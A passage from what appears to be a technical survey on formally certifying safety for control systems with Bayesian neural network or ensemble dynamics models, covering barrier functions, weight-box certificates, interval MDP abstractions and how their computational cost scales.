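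The proof is correct, but it does little to support a certificate. A prior with all its mass on a single maximiser is just as good by this criterion, yet it expresses no epistemic uncertainty, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the spread of five members is right. The theorem also assumes that all members maximise the likelihood of the same data, whereas Chua and colleagues train theirs on resampled data sets. As mentioned earlier, Izmailov and colleagues found that ensembles predict more like Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference does. This is better evidence for the Bayesian reading, but similar average predictions don't make the members independent draws.

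### Where the true plant has to lie

A trained network will almost never match the plant exactly, so the engineer has to assume that the plant is close to the list in some sense. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) make such an assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. Each member of their ensemble predicts an ellipsoid of possible states for every step of a plan. They assume that at each step the real state lies in at least one of these ellipsoids, not necessarily the same member's each time. They also allow it to lie between the ellipsoids, in their convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them all). Their safe set is convex, so if it contains all the ellipsoids, it also contains the hull. The puck's safe set is not convex, so the hull can include the obstacle when two members predict paths on different sides of it.

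A plant whose dynamics lie between those of the members can reach states that do not lie between theirs, so it can be unsafe even if the safe set is convex and every member is safe. In the example with members A and B, a fixed plant that always moves to the midpoint of the two predictions, $(2y,2x)$, goes from $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$, $(0,4)$, $(8,0)$ and $(0,16)$, and is unsafe at the fourth step. Both members stay safe from the same start, reaching $(0,0)$ by the second step and remaining there.

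Propagating boxes covers this case, because a box that contains every member's prediction also contains every mixture of them. By induction, the boxes contain all trajectories of any plant whose next state always lies in the hull of the members' predictions for the current state, even if the mixture differs from state to state. So the looser calculation proves more than switching safety. It also works with obstacles, since any box that touches one fails the check.

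The hull may not contain the plant's next state. If the plant and the five members were six independent draws from the same posterior, each would have a $1/6$ chance of giving the highest value of a state variable and a $1/6$ chance of giving the lowest. The plant's value would then fall outside the members' range with probability $2/6$. Reducing this to 5 per cent would take 39 members, and that is for one state variable at one step. Adding a margin to each prediction, as Gronauer and colleagues do with ellipsoids, takes less computation than adding members and also makes a miss less likely, provided that the margin is wide enough.

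### Controllers that must satisfy every member

Gronauer and colleagues use their ellipsoids to correct the actions of a reinforcement learning agent while it trains. At each time step, an optimiser looks for a plan that changes the agent's action as little as possible, keeps the ellipsoids of all five members within the constraints, and ends in a set of states from which a backup controller is known to be safe. Each member keeps its own trajectory over the whole plan, so this is the every-member requirement. If no plan meets these conditions, the system continues with the previous one.

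Gronauer and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone with 12 state variables. It caused far fewer constraint violations than most competing methods, though generally not zero. On the pendulum, across 54 settings with five trials each, larger ensembles led to fewer violations. The paper warns that larger ensembles also make the controller more cautious, since one badly fitted member can rule out safe actions. Adding a rough physical model to each network, with parameters 20 per cent off, cut violations by about a factor of ten. This is consistent with the members sharing errors, because a physical model corrects all of them at once.

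Computation grows linearly with the number of ensemble members and cubically with the planning horizon, and Gronauer and colleagues used networks with at most 20 neurons per hidden layer. The ellipsoids are computed from a linear approximation of each network, so they are not guaranteed to contain even the states that the members themselves predict.

Luo and Ma impose a stronger requirement. They train a function of the state that is positive on a set of states they want to certify, and they require every member's predicted next state to stay in this set. The state then stays in the set whichever member is used at each step, so the condition implies switching safety for an unlimited horizon. On four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables, their method had no safety violations during training in four runs per task. Earlier methods had at least 80 unsafe trajectories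 on the simple pendulum. These results are better evidence than most because the violations were counted in the simulated environment rather than on the learned model. They are still not a proof, because Luo and Ma use sampling to search for states that break the condition, and they call the ensemble a heuristic stand-in for a region that contains the true next state.

Scenario-based predictive control also plans against a list of possible futures. *A Learning- and Scenario-based MPC Design for Nonlinear Systems in LPV Framework* (2022) samples many models from a BNN, groups similar ones and keeps the centre of each group. It also keeps the worst cases among the samples, since the centres alone would leave out rare but dangerous models. The plan must satisfy the constraints in every scenario. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses recorded prediction errors as scenarios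 instead of models. In its simulations, this led to significantly fewer violations near the constraints than the standard version of the controller did. An advantage of recorded errors is that they include mistakes that all members of an ensemble would share.

Other papers use ensembles for different purposes. The controller in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) avoids other moving agents. It reduces the members' predictions to a mean and a covariance, which are not enough to tell whether each member is safe. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) combines several learned backup controllers and switches to the one with the highest calibrated safety value. The controller switches to improve safety, whereas $P_{switch}$ assumes the least favourable choice.

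### Disagreement over many steps

Shahid and colleagues examined how ensembles perform when each prediction becomes the input for the next. They simulated a cart-and-pole system with four state variables and trained on 500 seconds of motion in steps of 0.01 seconds. One test continued the training trajectory, and another used a new starting state and a different pattern of pushes. They ran the whole experiment with no noise, low noise and high noise.

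Predictions one step ahead were accurate in all tests, and their error bands matched the added noise. For longer predictions, Shahid and colleagues used the same ensemble member throughout each simulated trajectory (TS∞). These predictions were accurate for the first few time steps, but then their error bands became very wide. They had planned to evaluate 100 seconds but cut this to 10 because the prediction intervals of every method they tried had diverged before then.

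Good one-step accuracy is therefore not evidence that an ensemble can support a certificate over a long horizon. The test was hard, though, because the pushes followed a fixed schedule regardless of the pole's motion, and the pole had turned about 33 times by the end of the training run. A stabilising controller would correct many of the deviations that grew unchecked here. The wide bands at least show the ensemble's uncertainty, so a check against every member would not certify such a system.

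Seo and colleagues treat any state where disagreement exceeds a threshold as unsafe. Their system plans with a world model, which compresses camera images into a short vector and predicts how that vector changes. They set the threshold so that transitions like those in the training data rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar transitions that go unnoticed.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a case in which the warning fails. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement measure of Seo and colleagues stayed low everywhere, including inside the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. A larger ensemble wouldn't have helped, and exact Bayesian inference would probably have missed the change too, because the training data contained no trace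 of it.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the car then observes. When recent errors grow, their controller considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the least safe of them. In the same test, this controller steered away in time. The correction starts only after errors appear, so it can protect a running system but cannot justify a safety probability calculated before the first run.

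## Barrier functions and safe weight sets for long horizons

A barrier function turns safety over many steps into a condition on a single step. It assigns each state a number that is low where the plant starts and high where it is unsafe. If this number grows slowly on average, the plant is unlikely to become unsafe soon. By contrast, the backward recursion computes a new table of values for every time step, and a verifier that encloses trajectories has to follow them to the end of the horizon.

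### The barrier conditions and their bound

Let $C$ be the safe set and $X_0$ the set of possible starting states. A stochastic barrier function $B$ satisfies four conditions:

$$B(x)\ge 0 \text{ everywhere},\qquad B(x)\ge 1 \text{ for } x\notin C,\qquad B(x)\le\gamma \text{ for } x\in X_0,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[B(x_{k+1})\mid x_k=x\right]\le B(x)+c \quad\text{for } x\in C.$$

It follows that

$$\Pr\left[x_k\notin C \text{ for some } k\le N\right]\;\le\;\gamma+cN.$$

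To see why, we can stop each trajectory at its first unsafe state. The average of $B$ over all trajectories starts at no more than $\gamma$ and grows by at most $c$ per step, so after $N$ steps it is at most $\gamma+cN$. Since $B$ is at least 1 for every stopped trajectory and is never negative, this average is at least the fraction of trajectories that stopped, which is the probability of an accident.

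With $\gamma=0.01$ and $c=0.001$, the risk over 10 steps is at most 0.02. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1.01, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1. Certifying a safety probability of 0.95 over 1,000 steps with the same $\gamma$ requires $c$ to be at most 0.00004. If $c$ were zero, the bound would be $\gamma$ for any horizon, but $c$ cannot be zero when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded. At every step, the noise then has at least some minimum positive chance of moving the plant out of the set, so the plant eventually leaves it with probability one.

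How small $c$ can be depends heavily on the choice of $B$. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use a test system that in one dimension reads $x_{k+1}=0.5\,x_k+v_k$, where the noise has standard deviation 0.1. Suppose that $|x|\ge1$ is unsafe and the state starts within 0.1 of zero. For $B(x)=x^2$, the expected next value is $0.25x^2+0.01$, so $c=0.01$. Higher powers do much better:

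| Barrier | $\gamma$ | $c$ | Risk bound, $N=10$ | Risk bound, $N=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | above 1 |
| $x^4$ | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | 0.0037 | 0.36 |
| $x^6$ | 0.000001 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 | 0.034 |

The true risk over 1,000 steps is below $10^{-14}$, so even the best of these bounds is extremely loose.

### What to check when the dynamics model is a BNN

Under per-step sampling, the expectation in the fourth condition runs over the weights as well as the noise:

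$$\int \mathbb{E}_v\left[B\big(f^w(x,\pi(x))+v\big)\right]p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw\;\le\;B(x)+c\quad\text{for } x\in C.$$

The result bounds the risk when the weights change at every step. To check the condition with a weight box, one can first replace $B$ with the smaller of $B$ and 1, which preserves all four conditions. Weights outside a box of mass $m$ then add at most $1-m$ to $c$. For the puck, a central box with a half-width of five standard deviations leaves out a mass of about 0.0003. This mass adds to the risk bound at every step, contributing 0.003 over 10 steps and 0.32 over 1,000.

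Under per-trajectory sampling, the condition must hold separately for each weight vector in a set $W$ of known posterior mass, with the expectation over the noise alone. Every plant in $W$ then has a risk of at most $\gamma+cN$. If $W$ has mass at least $1-\delta$, this two-level guarantee implies that the overall risk is at most $\delta+\gamma+cN$. The mass outside $W$ now counts only once, however long the horizon is.

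A barrier for the averaged model does not bound the risk under fixed weights. In the earlier drift example, the state moves by $+1$ or $-1$ per step and is unsafe at $|x|=10$. When the drift is drawn anew at each step, the function $x^2/100$ grows by 0.01 per step on average, which bounds the risk over 10 steps by 0.1. If the drift is drawn once and kept, the risk over the same 10 steps is 1.

If the same barrier function is used for every weight vector in $W$, the bound also covers a plant that switches between them at every step. A fixed plant doesn't need this coverage, and requiring it can make a certificate impossible to find. In the previous section's example with members A and B, each member has a barrier with $c=0$ and $\gamma<1$, but no single function of this kind works for both, because applying A and then B causes an accident.

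### Barriers for neural networks with fixed weights

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala et al., 2022) certifies dynamics models with a single set of weights and Gaussian noise on the output, which don't represent epistemic uncertainty. The method searches for $B$ among polynomials that are sums of squares, which are never negative and whose coefficients a convex optimiser can find. A polynomial of degree one can't work, because a linear function that is never negative must be constant. Since the network is not a polynomial, the method divides the safe set into regions and encloses the network between two linear functions in each. The optimiser then minimises $\gamma+cN$.

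The tests cover ten network architectures for systems with two to six state variables, and all use barriers of degree four. For a pendulum model with one hidden layer, the certified probability of safety is 0.995. With five hidden layers, it is 0.124 with 480 regions and 0.492 with 1,920. For a cart-pole model with one hidden layer, the certified probability is 0.599 with 3,840 regions, and the computation takes nearly four hours.

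These figures appear to cover a single time step. The paper doesn't state a horizon for them, but one entry combines $c=0.531$ with a certified probability of 0.468, and with that $c$ the formula would give a negative bound for two steps. The pendulum's 0.995 comes with $c=0.005$, so the same barrier certifies a probability of about 0.95 over 10 steps and gives no guarantee over 200.

Mazouz and colleagues also add a controller that acts only in regions where $B$ grows too fast, and steers the state towards the minimum of $B$. With the linear enclosures, the controller reduces $c$ to $10^{-6}$ in every case that needed it. At that rate, 1,000 steps add only 0.001 to the risk, so these certificates could cover long horizons. The derivation of the controller assumes that every sum of squares is convex, but $(x^2-1)^2$, for example, is not. The algorithm recomputes the growth of $B$ after choosing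 each action, so this mistake should make the controller less effective without invalidating the bound.

A successor, *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues, 2024), does include learned uncertainty, but it fits the dynamics with a Gaussian process instead of a BNN. It bounds the error of the fit with a stated probability and repeatedly removes the worst actions until the remaining ones keep the true system safe with the required probability. In its case studies, more training data resulted in a larger set of permitted actions.

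### A safe box of weights for a Bayesian controller

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove safety for an unlimited horizon, and for every trajectory instead of with some probability. In their setting the controller is the BNN. The plant is known and has no noise, and the controller draws its weights from a posterior. With Gaussian weights, any action has some chance of occurring, however extreme it is, so such a controller is almost never safe with certainty. Lechner and colleagues therefore look for a box of weights that is safe, centred on the posterior means $\mu_i$:

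$$W_\epsilon=\prod_i\,[\mu_i-\epsilon,\;\mu_i+\epsilon].$$

The certificate is a second, ordinary neural network $g$ that defines the set of states where $g(x)\ge0$. This set must contain all starting states and no unsafe ones. From any state in the set, every weight vector in $W_\epsilon$ must lead to a state in the set. By induction, no trajectory can then leave the set, even if the controller draws new weights at every step.

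The search alternates between training and checking:

1. Train $g$ on sampled states, labelled as inside or outside the set.
2. Use a constraint solver to look for a violation, such as a state in the set that some weight vector in the box sends out of it.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 1. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.
4. Increase $\epsilon$ and repeat, starting from the current $g$, until a search fails or runs out of time.

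The solver handles the weight box exactly. Batten and colleagues named products of unknown weights and unit outputs as the obstacle to exact methods for BNNs. Here the hidden units are ReLUs, whose outputs $z$ are never negative. The weighted sums entering the next layer can therefore take exactly the values between $(M-\epsilon)z+(b-\epsilon)$ and $(M+\epsilon)z+(b+\epsilon)$, where $M$ and $b$ are the mean weights and biases. Both limits are linear in $z$, so the products disappear. Inputs to the first layer can have either sign, so the method splits them into positive and negative parts.

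The benchmarks are an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum with piecewise linear dynamics, and a task in which an agent avoids an approaching intruder. The table gives the size of the largest box that the full method proved safe, in standard deviations $\sigma$ of the weights.

| Benchmark | Bayesian weights from the second layer on | Bayesian weights in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | $2\sigma$ (760 s) | $0.5\sigma$ (96 s) |
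| Pendulum | $2\sigma$ (40 s) | $1.5\sigma$ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | $2\sigma$ (154 s) | $1.5\sigma$ (225 s) |

Without retraining on violations, only one of the six searches succeeded, with a box of $0.2\sigma$. The full method also labels random states in advance by simulating whether they lead to an accident. When these labels were removed, both collision-avoidance searches failed.

Once a box of weights passes the safety check, the controller rejects any weights outside it, so the guarantee holds however little of the posterior probability the box contains. For a network as large as the puck's, a box of $2\sigma$ contains almost none of that probability, so one would have to draw each weight separately from its own interval instead of drawing whole weight vectors until one falls inside the box.

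### Swapping the roles of controller and plant

Rejecting weights outside the box works when the BNN is the controller, because the designer decides which weights it uses. If the BNN is the dynamics model, the weights describe a physical plant, and the designer can't choose properties such as its friction. Discarding the weights outside the box would assume that none of them describes the real plant. The engineer has to count their posterior mass as possible failure instead, so the mass inside the box, which didn't matter for the controller, becomes the certified lower bound on the probability of safety.

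Suppose a similar search found a safe set of states for the puck with a fixed controller and every dynamics model in a weight box, ignoring noise. Under per-trajectory sampling, the probability of staying safe forever would be at least the mass of the box. A $2\sigma$ box, the largest in the benchmarks, would give a bound of $6\times10^{-12}$. A $5\sigma$ box would give 0.9997, but the controller would also have to keep far more extreme plants safe. Under per-step sampling, weights are redrawn at every step and must fall in the box each time, so even the $5\sigma$ box gives only 0.73 for 1,000 steps, and the bound tends to zero as the horizon grows.

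The solver's encoding still works if the dynamics model and the controller are both ReLU networks. The state and action inputs to the dynamics model's first layer can be positive or negative, so this is the harder case in the right-hand column of the table. Adding process noise is a bigger change. Gaussian noise would require either a limit on its size or a stochastic barrier for each weight vector in the box. Lechner and colleagues leave stochastic plants to future work.

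### A barrier built from posterior samples

Lefringhausen, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, avoid weight boxes by working with a list of sampled models. The plant is noise-free, its equations are polynomials with unknown parameters $\theta$, and the sensors measure only part of the state. A Markov chain Monte Carlo method draws parameters from the posterior. An optimiser then looks for a polynomial $h$ such that, for every training sample,

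$$h(f_\theta(x))\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(x),$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. A state with $h(x)\ge0$ then always leads to another such state. If the same $h$ also passes for every sample in a separate test set, the set it describes is safe for the true plant with a stated probability and confidence.

The test system is a two-dimensional neuron model with three unknown parameters, and the data are 2,000 noisy measurements of one state variable. From 696 training samples and 232 test samples, Lefringhausen and colleagues obtain a probability of 95 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. The test set is larger than necessary, because by the binomial formula 135 samples without a failure are enough when $h$ is fixed in advance.

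They repeated the procedure 50 times with new data. The optimiser found a candidate each time, 36 of the 50 candidates passed the test, and all 36 were valid for the true system. This agrees with the guarantee but is a weak check of it, because all 50 runs used the same true parameters, whereas the theorem assumes the true parameters are drawn from the prior and averages over such draws.

A BNN with 554 weights is very different from an equation of known form with three parameters. It would not need more test samples, but the theorem also requires independent draws from the exact posterior. Lefringhausen and colleagues keep only one in 151 steps of the chain to get nearly independent samples. The optimiser would also have to find a single barrier function that works for hundreds of different networks. Lefringhausen and colleagues note that this can be impossible when the samples vary widely,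 even if the true plant has a safe set, and suggest using more data, a better prior or fewer training samples.

### Credible sets for a learned energy function

The December 2025 work of Leung and Paré, *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, proves its condition for a whole credible set of models. A port-Hamiltonian model describes a system through its stored energy. The way its parts connect and lose energy is known, and a Gaussian process learns the energy function from data. If the inequality

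$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f_\theta(x)+G(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

holds for every model $\theta$ in a set of posterior mass $1-\eta$, the system stays where $h\ge0$ for all time with posterior probability at least $1-\eta$. Here $f_\theta$ is the uncontrolled motion, $G(x)u$ is the effect of the action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A safety filter changes the intended action as little as possible to satisfy the inequality.

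The barrier depends on the unknown energy, so Leung and Paré use one credible set for the energy and another for the motion. If these sets fail to contain the truth with probabilities of at most $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, safety is guaranteed with probability at least $1-(\eta_1+\eta_2)$. In one test, a mass on a spring must stay within limits on position and energy after 25 noisy observations. With both values at 0.05, the guaranteed probability is 0.90, while raising both to 0.5 lets the mass move more freely but guarantees nothing. In repeated trials with 20 observations each, violations became more common as $\eta_1+\eta_2$ increased. They became rarer with more training data.

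The credible set for the motion is an ellipsoid around the predicted motion at each state. It has one dimension per state variable, so it avoids the problem of many weights. However, the ellipsoids must contain the true motion at all states simultaneously. Leung and Paré assume this and outline how to obtain it for a Gaussian process, but a BNN lacks comparable bounds. They start from a radius of $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\eta_2)}$ at a single state, which is exact for a Gaussian in two dimensions but too small in higher dimensions. With $\eta_2=0.05$ and four state variables, as in the two-link arm they also simulate, the ellipsoid contains the true motion with probability 0.80 instead of 0.95.

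### Barriers compared with grids

Computing the final bound from a barrier does not require partitioning the state space. A polynomial of degree four has 70 coefficients for the puck's four state variables and 1,820 for twelve, while the number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. A longer horizon only requires a larger $N$ in the formula. It is difficult, however, to find a suitable function and prove that it meets the conditions at every state. For neural network dynamics, this often requires a partition again, such as the regions that Mazouz and colleagues use to enclose the network.

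Obstacles make a polynomial barrier harder to find, since a polynomial cannot jump to 1 at their edges. On a two-dimensional system with two small obstacles and a horizon of 10 steps, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues certified a safety probability of only 0.075 with a polynomial of degree 30. A neural network barrier reached 0.93 in an hour. A barrier with one constant value per cell also reached 0.93, in 69 seconds, but it needs a grid. On an eight-dimensional quadrotor model, the piecewise constant barrier certified 0.56, while the safety probability estimated from simulations was about 0.95.

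On a grid, backward recursion gives a bound at least as tight as the barrier's if both methods use the same cells and the same limits on the transition probabilities. With $j$ steps left, the recursion's upper bound on the risk in a cell is at most $B+cj$, because this holds for $j=0$ and each further step adds at most $c$. The recursion adapts its values to the time remaining, while the barrier uses one function for the whole horizon and so avoids computing and storing a table for every step. The barrier proves only that the system stays safe, so a puck that never leaves a corner can have a perfect certificate.

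Much recent work tries to make barriers easier to find and to prove valid. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) trains a neural network as the barrier, checks the barrier conditions by bound propagation, and uses the resulting bounds to guide training. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, build the proof into the training loss, so that a loss of zero means the barrier is valid. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) treats systems in which a larger state always leads to a larger next state, and reduces the proof to checks on finitely many cells at the boundary of the safe region. A puck that can pass an obstacle on either side has no such ordering in general. None of these three methods averages over a posterior on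 the weights of a dynamics model.

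## More state dimensions and longer horizons

The puck has four state variables, and Wicker and colleagues certify it over 50 steps. A small drone has about twelve state variables and may take thousands of control steps in one flight. Certifying it would take far more cells, and the bound would have to remain useful despite losses that build up along the trajectory.

### The cost of a grid

If each of $n$ state variables is divided into $m$ intervals, the grid has $m^n$ cells. The backward recursion needs one bound per cell at each of $N$ time steps, so certification takes on the order of $Nm^n$ one-step bounds. Searching over actions multiplies this by $t^c$, where $c$ is the number of action components and $t$ is the number of values tried for each. A single bound takes little computation with interval propagation, which Wicker and colleagues say is equivalent to four ordinary passes through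 the network. They add that the computation required by the tighter method of Berrada and colleagues also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

For layout V1, the puck's table of actions has $35\times35\times5\times5=30{,}625$ cells. Over 50 steps, this requires about 1.5 million one-step bounds, or 153 million if the algorithm tries 100 actions in each cell. On 90 logical processor cores, certification over 50 steps took about 6 hours and synthesis took about 8 hours. Certification used about 1.3 core-seconds per bound. The synthesis time does not fit the formula, which predicts 100 times as much work as certification for the same horizon and effort per bound. Synthesis probably used much less computation on each bound or covered fewer steps.

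If the puck could also move up and down, the extra position and velocity would multiply the number of cells by $35\times5=175$, to 5.4 million, and certification would take 44 days on the same machine. With a third force component as well, taking ten values, synthesis would take 1,750 times as long, or about 1.6 years. With twelve state variables at the same resolution, certification alone would take about 640,000 years.

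Extending the horizon adds little computation compared with adding state dimensions, since doubling $N$ only doubles the work. This holds only if the time step stays the same length, as explained below.

### What the high-dimensional results cover

The 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues claims to handle problems with more than ten dimensions, and the later paper includes a puck problem with 48 dimensions. Both claims are about a single time step.

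| Agent | State variables | Steps certified |
|---|---|---|
| Planar car | 3 | several, number not stated |
| Puck, Simple Navigation | 4 | 30 |
| Puck, layouts V1, V2 and Zigzag | 4 | 50 |
| Hovercraft | 5 | several, number not stated |
| MuJoCo ball robot | 8, not all partitioned | number not stated |
| MuJoCo car robot | 23 | 1 |
| Extended puck | up to 32 (48 with actions) | 1 |

The text of the 2021 paper calls the car robot 25-dimensional, but its table lists 23 state variables and 2 control inputs, so the 25 probably includes the inputs. The extended puck's 48 dimensions seem to include inputs too. Wicker and colleagues describe the puck by $3n$ numbers ($n$ positions, $n$ velocities and $n$ action components), so 48 would mean 32 state variables.

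For the car robot, the certified property is that the next action does not move the robot away from the goal. For the extended puck, the goal moves with the agent, and the bound is on the probability of reaching the current intermediate goal in one step. Computing this bound requires only the neighbouring cells, so the algorithm does not have to build the full grid. In the largest case, the bound is about 0.5.

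A one-step probability bound of 0.5 guarantees very little over a whole run. One could multiply such bounds along a chain of intermediate goals if each bound holds at every state where the previous step may end. Ten steps at 0.5 would then give a bound of about 0.001. A bound of 0.9 over 50 steps would require about 0.998 at each step.

These experiments show that bound propagation works with many inputs, but not that the recursion does. Wicker and colleagues say that certifying the entire state space is infeasible at these sizes.

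### Losses along the path

The recursion treats any noise outside a box as failure, which multiplies the bound by $\eta^n$ at every step. So a state that needs at least $j$ steps to reach the goal cannot have a bound above $\eta^{nj}$, even if the weights are known exactly and the cells are infinitely small.

| $\eta$ | Half-width of the noise box | Cap, 10 steps, $n=4$ | Cap, 50 steps, $n=4$ | Cap, 50 steps, $n=12$ |
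|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $2.58\sigma$ | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| 0.999 | $3.29\sigma$ | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 0.9999 | $3.89\sigma$ | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Wicker and colleagues use $\eta = 0.99$, which is too low for long paths. Raising it to 0.9999 makes the noise box about 50% wider and removes nearly all of the loss. Their published averages probably leave out the $\eta$ factor. For reaching a goal, the loss depends on the number of steps the puck needs, so a horizon of 1,000 does not weaken the bound for a state ten steps away. For safety alone, the loss grows with the horizon, because the puck has to survive every step and the bound is capped at $\eta^{nN}$.

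Posterior mass outside the weight boxes has the same effect. For the puck's 554 weights, a central box with a half-width of four standard deviations holds 0.966 of the posterior, which caps the certified probability for a 50-step path at 0.17. A half-width of five standard deviations raises the cap to 0.98.

The size of the cells causes a loss that is harder to remove. At each step the recursion uses the worst state in the cell, as though an opponent could shift the puck's state anywhere within its cell before the step. On the published grid, this opponent can change a velocity component by up to 0.08, the width of a velocity cell, while the controller's strongest push changes it by only 0.07 in one step.

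Some cells outside the goal contain all velocities with both components between $-0.04$ and $0.04$. If the controller pushes with full force in the positive direction, a puck in such a cell with velocity $-0.04$ ends the step with velocity $0.033$, which is still in the cell's range. The puck moves 0.014, less than the 0.02 width of a position cell. So for every possible push, some state in the cell stays in the cell. The cell has value 0 at the final step, so it also has value 0 one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If the model matches the true equations, the recursion as printed can't certify a puck that starts at rest on such a grid, for any controller or horizon length.

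The cells have to be narrower than the change the controller can make in one step, so shorter time steps require more computation. Halving the time step halves that change, so the cells must be half as wide in every dimension, and covering the same length of time takes twice as many steps. For four state variables, the computation grows by a factor of $2\times2^4=32$.

### Deeper and wider networks

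To test the effect of depth, Wicker and colleagues trained BNNs with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each and certified a learned controller for each over the first half of the V1 state space. The average bound was 0.811 with one layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. The three models fit the data about equally well and the controllers looked similar, so most of the decline probably comes from the certification method. Interval limits become looser with each layer, and the number of weights rises from 136 to 448, which reduces the probability mass of a weight box of given width.

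With more samples from the posterior, the average for three layers rose to 0.867, at 1.5 times the run time. For many states, the bound rose from zero to above 0.6. This suggests that the shallower models were undersampled too, since the refined figure for three layers exceeds the original one for a single layer. However, Batten and colleagues found overcounting in the released 2020 code, and it gets worse as boxes are added. If the depth experiment used weight boxes and the same routine, some of the improvement is an error.

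In the 2021 paper, a one-step experiment on the car robot shows the same sensitivity. More samples and wider weight boxes both raised the bound, though Wicker and colleagues warn that boxes can become too wide to pass the check. The later paper also varies network width, up to 1,000 hidden units, but again only for one step.

### Interval Markov decision processes

An interval Markov decision process is a finite model in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two limits. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, build one from a neural network with Gaussian noise, and they do it without truncating the noise:

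1. Rescale the state so that the noise has unit variance and is independent in each direction, then divide the state space into cells.
2. For each cell and action, use linear propagation to enclose the network's predictions.
3. For each possible next cell, find the predictions in the enclosure that make landing there least and most likely. For a given prediction, the probability is a product of erf terms.
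4. Compute the controller with the highest guaranteed probability of success, assuming that an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities within the limits.

The gain over truncation comes from step 3. In one dimension, suppose the predictions for a cell lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the noise has standard deviation 0.2, and the next cell is $[0,1]$. The probability of landing in the next cell is lowest (0.976) when the prediction is 0.4 or 0.6, and highest (0.988) when it is 0.5. Truncation with $\eta=0.99$ adds 0.52 to each side of the box of predictions, so the box extends beyond the cell, and if the neighbouring cell is unsafe, the bound is zero. With $\eta=0.95$, the box just fits, and the bound is 0.95.

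The method also gives an upper bound on the probability of success, which helps show where the grid is too coarse. Adams and colleagues start with large cells and repeatedly split those with a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds and wide limits on the transitions leading into them. They split each cell along the direction that the network stretches most. On a car model with three state variables, seven actions and an obstacle to overtake, this took 36 minutes on a laptop. The final partition had about 10,000 cells, a fifth of what a uniform grid at the finest resolution would need. Most of the small cells were around the corners of the obstacle.

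Their largest test has five state variables and networks with five hidden layers of 100 units. It took about two hours and used 15,000 cells, which is fewer than seven per dimension if they were spread evenly. For a large part of the state space, the bounds show that runs succeed either almost always or almost never. The listed noise variance of 0.05 is inconsistent with the near-certain successes, because three of the variables must stay between $-0.4$ and $0.4$, and noise of that variance would push at least one of them out in a single step with probability 0.2 or more. A standard deviation of 0.05 would be consistent with these results.

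All of these networks have fixed weights, so the experiments do not show that the method works on BNN dynamics. Extending it to a posterior that is a list of samples looks feasible. Computing the limits for each sampled network and averaging them gives valid limits when a network is drawn from that list at each step. The five-variable model took 1.5 hours to build, so 500 samples would take about a month on the same laptop. Adaptive splitting should be easier to carry over, because the recursion of Wicker and colleagues accepts any partition. The recursion has no upper bound to guide the splitting, but a simulated success rate could be used instead. If adaptive splitting reduced the computing time by the same factor of five for the puck that moves in three dimensions, certification would take 9 days instead of 44.

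The number of transitions is a further obstacle. Gaussian noise can carry the state from any cell to any other, so the puck's 30,625 cells have 938 million pairs of limits for each action. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) addresses this problem, and *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) concerns tighter abstractions than intervals. Independent noise helps, because the chance of landing in a cell is then a product of one factor per state variable, and $35+35+5+5=80$ pairs of limits describe all the transitions from one cell under one action. With a BNN, this product form holds for each weight vector but fails for the average over the posterior, because an error in the weights can shift several state variables together.

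*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) also uses interval models, for nonlinear systems with additive noise. In these models, the adversary can choose a different probability each time the same cell and action recur. If the intervals contained the transition probabilities of every network in a weight set, such a model would cover both a plant with fixed weights from that set and one that switches between weights in the set.

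Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the transition probabilities directly from data, without a neural network. They use kernel density estimation, which spreads each recorded transition over nearby states and adds up the results. This requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, but the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. With $M$ samples and $d$ state variables, the error shrinks in proportion to $M^{-1/(3+d)}$, so halving it takes 128 times as much data for four variables and about 33,000 times as much for twelve. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it applies as the amount of data grows without limit.

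### Partitioning only some of the variables

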